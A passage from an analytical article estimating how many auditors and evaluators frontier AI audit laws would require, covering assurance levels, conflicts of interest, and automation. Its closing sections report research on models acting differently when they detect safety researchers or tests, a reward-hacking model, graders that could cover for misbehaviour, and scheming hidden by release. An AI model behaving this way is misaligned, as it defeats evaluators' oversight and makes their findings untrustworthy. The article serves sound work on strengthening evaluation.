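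Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are planning a bill in Congress that would deal with the delay more directly. Jacobs told Irwin that the bill would gradually build up a system of IVOs and have the government do some of the work in the meantime. The government's team could then be a fourth candidate in the draw for Larkfield's biology evaluator, as long as the government did not staff it by hiring from the other three.

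## How many qualified people the mandates would need

Any plan to increase the supply of evaluators, such as the one Jacobs describes, needs a target. The laws and bills contain enough detail for a rough estimate, as long as readers can see which numbers are guesses and replace them with their own. This estimate covers a yearly compliance audit of each frontier developer, as in Illinois, and outside tests of its major new models for each serious risk, as in the EU's Code of Practice.

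### A low and a high estimate

We measure demand in person-weeks (one person working for one week). The demand for audits is the number of developers × audits a year × people on each team × weeks per audit. The demand for evaluations is the number of developers × major releases a year × risk areas × people on each team × weeks per evaluation.

Legal texts supply some of the values. The EU code names four risks and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and its drafters expected 5 to 15 providers. For frequency, Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill, part of the Mass Wins Act, would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. None of these texts sets a team size, so the team sizes are assumptions.

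| Quantity | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 15 | Within the EU drafters' range |
| Audits per developer per year | 1 | 1 | Illinois law |
| Audit team | 5 people for 12 weeks | 15 people for 26 weeks | Assumption |
| Major releases per developer per year | 3 | 6 | Low case matches the Massachusetts interval; high case is an assumption |
| Risk areas | 4 | 4 | EU code |
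| Evaluation team for each risk | 4 people for 4 weeks | 8 people for 6 weeks | Four weeks comes from the EU code; the rest is an assumption |
| Working weeks per person per year | 40 | 40 | Assumption, leaving time for holidays, training and new methods |

In the low case, audits take 10 × 1 × 5 × 12 = 600 person-weeks and evaluations take 10 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,920. The total is 2,520 person-weeks, or 63 full-time staff. In the high case, audits take 15 × 1 × 15 × 26 = 5,850 person-weeks and evaluations take 15 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 17,280. The total is 23,130 person-weeks, or about 578 full-time staff.

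The high figure is nine times the low one, although no single assumed value more than triples. For evaluations, the number of releases and the team size both double, while the number of developers and the test length both rise by half. Because these values are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the total.

Evaluations make up about three-quarters of the work in both cases, and people who can test a frontier model are much harder to find than compliance auditors. The low case needs 48 evaluators, or 12 for each of the four risk areas, and the high case needs 432, or 108 for each. One area covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so 12 people would be spread thinly across it.

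A yearly average also understates demand in busy months. If five developers wanted tests for new models in the same four weeks, they would need 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 evaluators at once, even with the small teams of the low case. The 48 evaluators could do the work only if some developers waited. Avoiding those delays would mean paying spare staff for the rest of the year.

The low case could still be too high. Illinois's mandate will probably cover fewer companies than the EU code, the code exempts some models that resemble their predecessors, and one set of tests may satisfy several laws. But neither case includes evaluators stationed permanently inside companies. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Two per developer would add 20 people to the low case. Six per developer, the number METR has assigned to Anthropic,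 would add 60 and almost double the low case.

### How the assurance levels change the estimate

The size of an audit team depends on how sure the auditor needs to be. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each level, auditors get everything available at the level below, and more.

| Level | Length | What auditors can do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
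|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system over an interface, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, remove all safeguards, interview staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
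| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect the inner workings of every model, examine any decision, monitor changes continuously | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the computing hardware, inspect sites at short notice, compare the findings of separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

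Suppose Larkfield tells its auditor that it has trained no other large models this year. At AAL-1, the auditor takes Larkfield's word for it. At AAL-2, the auditor sees records of how the company allocated its computing power but assumes nobody has falsified them. At AAL-3, the auditor can account for that computing power closely enough to notice most large hidden training runs. At AAL-4, the auditor checks the hardware itself, in case Larkfield has tampered with the records.

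Audits that involve more access also need more staff. One small organisation can carry out an AAL-1 audit, while AAL-2 may need subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors working for years, paid by someone other than the company being audited. AAL-4 needs separate teams with "no shared dependencies", and probably government involvement. Two teams could not share a biology laboratory, which would be a serious problem if only three in the world were qualified.

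The paper gives costs but no headcounts. If we also assume that a person-week costs $10,000 including overheads, the cost of an AAL-1 audit would cover 30 to 60 person-weeks, and that of an AAL-2 audit at least 100. An AAL-3 audit at $4 million a year would cover 400. The low case allows 60 person-weeks for each audit, which is roughly an AAL-1 audit, and the high case allows 390, which is close to AAL-3. The comparison is loose because Brundage and colleagues count tests of the model as part of the audit and call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

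The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If a person-week costs $10,000, raising all ten audits in the low case from 60 to 100 person-weeks would take only ten more full-time staff. Companies' reluctance to open their records may be a bigger obstacle to AAL-2 than the number of auditors. In January the researchers expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if there was investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in its length and use of staff interviews, but it examined one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

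### Matching the development team role for role

In an interview with Krywko, Chiodo demanded that an audit team mirror the development team role for role. This would require larger audit teams.

Larkfield might divide its development work into 15 roles, including collecting data, designing rewards for training, running the computing clusters, securing the weights, building safety filters and testing for biological risk. If each role needed its own auditor, the low case would require a team of 15 instead of five. Ten more auditors at each of ten developers for 12 weeks would add 1,200 person-weeks and raise the total from 63 staff to 93.

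The monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic in March supports Chiodo's concern, because finding it took knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Similarly, an auditor who has never designed training rewards may not recognise one that encourages a model to cheat. That auditor would have to ask Larkfield's staff whether the design was sound, and an outside audit is supposed to avoid relying on them in this way.

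But Chiodo's rule is probably too strict as a legal requirement. One experienced engineer can understand several of these roles, and an auditor can often judge work without being able to do it. An evaluator who can't build a filter can still attack Larkfield's filters to find out whether they block dangerous questions. The rule would be more useful as a check on coverage. The audit report could list the development roles and who examined each, so readers would see if nobody had examined the design of the training rewards.

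### Who is actually available

No official count of qualified people exists, and one would overstate the supply because many of them cannot take a given job. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. Until such reports exist, the supply side of this estimate can only be illustrative.

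Suppose 200 people outside the developers can test frontier models well. About half work for the UK's AI Security Institute, which no developer can hire. If half of the remaining 100 are busy with other work, 50 would be available, barely enough for the 48 evaluators needed in the low case. If conflicts of interest exclude a quarter of the 50 for any one developer, Larkfield can choose from about 37. The evaluators' expertise would also have to match the number needed for each of the four risks, which is unlikely.

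Conflicts of interest could easily exclude more than a quarter of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of privately held AI companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. A similar rule could exclude many people in a field this small and sociable. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of frontier companies work on audits as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, which would keep their knowledge available without putting them in charge.

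The conditions proposed in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would improve evaluations but worsen the shortage of evaluators. The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, which could exclude large consultancies and so reduce supply. It also asks each company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which would raise demand.

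Politics may further reduce the number of eligible evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A government that distrusts the movement could reject an evaluator because of these ties, even though they are not a financial interest in a developer.

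Security rules also exclude some qualified people. An AAL-4 audit may require government clearances, and export controls can limit what foreign nationals may see, so a Canadian biologist with the right skills might be unable to read the relevant files in California. Evaluation organizations must also protect their own computers, which means paying security staff who don't test models. METR reports that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

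Other skilled people already have work to do. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. At $10,000 a person-week, that would pay for all the work in the low case for nearly three years. But METR plans to spend it on projects including research on autonomous capabilities, tracking how AI speeds up its own development, and investigating incidents. This work is valuable, and a law that pulled METR's staff away from it would set it back.

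### What could enlarge the supply

There should be enough money for the low case, which would cost about $25 million a year at the same rate. The high case would cost about $231 million. Higher pay could attract people who work for developers, though developers can raise their own offers. New evaluators would also need time to gain experience, however much they were paid.

Training takes time because newcomers learn mostly from people who already do the work. If each of the 50 available evaluators trained one newcomer a year, each newcomer could train others the next year, and nobody left, the number would double annually and reach the 432 evaluators in the high case in just over three years. This is optimistic because training takes time away from testing. A law with a fixed start date gives organisations a reason to start training people, as supporters of the Illinois audit argue, but with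 13 months left before the audits begin, there is time for only about one doubling.

Universities could help supply qualified evaluators faster. Brundage and colleagues propose extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. People without accreditation could do limited tasks under supervision. A biology department has far more virologists than any AI evaluation organization does, and they could work part-time without giving up their careers. They would still need secure computers and someone experienced to show them how to get the best performance from a model.

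Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask". She does not think the problem is insurmountable, but she expects that solving it will take a strong, concerted effort. Brundage also works at AVERI, so her view is not independent of his paper.

Existing professional firms could supply people faster than universities. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) rated six kinds of firm on five criteria. Only evaluation firms rated high for AI expertise, but they rated low for experience of compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms rated high for everything except AI expertise. Security audit firms rated high for managing risk and protecting secrets, but low for AI expertise. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about whole categories of firm, made before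 the Illinois law, but they support the case for joint teams of accountants and evaluators.

The paper also suggests that the biggest accounting firms would probably find this market too small. The estimate supports this, because the ten audits in the low case would bring in only about $6 million a year in total. A large firm might still want the work for its prestige, or to win business from companies that use AI. But the largest firms also have the most clients, and so the most conflicts of interest.

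Evaluators will be easier to find for some of the four risks than for others. Thousands of people already attack computer systems for a living, so finding 12 who can learn to test models for hacking should be feasible. For loss of control, there is no older profession to recruit from. Extra staff in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, so there could be 63 evaluators and auditors in total and still none for one of the risks.

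### How far AI tools can replace people

AI tools can already do some of the most tedious work. In Transluce's August study of how models respond to different users, an AI model read the reasoning from 14,066 test runs and flagged the few in which the tested model mentioned the user's identity or suspected it was being tested. Reading all 14,066 at two minutes each would have taken a person almost 12 full-time weeks. If tools like this halved the time evaluations take, the low case would fall from 63 staff to 39 and the high case from 578 to 362.

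Automation suits repeated tests with clear results. Software can also continuously monitor a model's behaviour for changes, which Brundage and colleagues recommend because a system can change within days of an audit. But they warn that auditors may respond to higher stakes by running more tests, which would cancel out some of the savings. It is harder to automate interviews, decisions about what to test, and judgements about whether a laboratory protocol would work.

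Relying on automated results is also risky. The AI agents that METR and Redwood used in their OpenAI investigation were often unreliable. Newer models may do better, but automated tests can also miss dangerous tendencies. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that tended to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

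They also warn that a model used as a grader could be fooled, or could even help the model under test hide its misbehaviour. If Larkfield's evaluator used Larkfield's own model to grade the results, both could have the same blind spots. A grader from another company would reduce this risk, and people could check a random sample of its decisions. The evaluator would then need fewer people to read transcripts, but those people would need enough skill to notice the grader's mistakes.

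### Problems that more staff would not solve

Extra evaluators could repeat the problem identified in the Transluce study, that models adapt to who the user appears to be. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

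When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 identities were AI safety researchers, but they made up eight of the ten with the largest overall effect.

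Of 24 models tested from six families, 22 were less confident in their own behaviour when the user was named as Askell than when the user was an ordinary person, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in 64 per cent of cases. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63 per cent, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning will therefore often find no sign that the user's identity affected the answer.

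None of this shows that models hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The tasks were narrow, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. It still affects how much a larger team can achieve. If one evaluator misses something by chance, a second may find it. But if Larkfield's model identifies both as safety researchers and treats them differently from ordinary users, both results will be wrong in the same direction, and adding a third evaluator will make the mistake look better supported.

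Evaluators could work under ordinary names, which would cost almost nothing. This might not be enough, because models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt, who worked on the study, told Krywko that such sampling does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both methods, and only the developer can provide records of ordinary use.

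Hiring more evaluators also cannot make up for testing the wrong version of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's mentions of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They warn that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another goal, can also increase during training and then no longer be visible by release. A small team with access to versions saved during training could find a problem that a much larger team would miss if it tested only the finished model.
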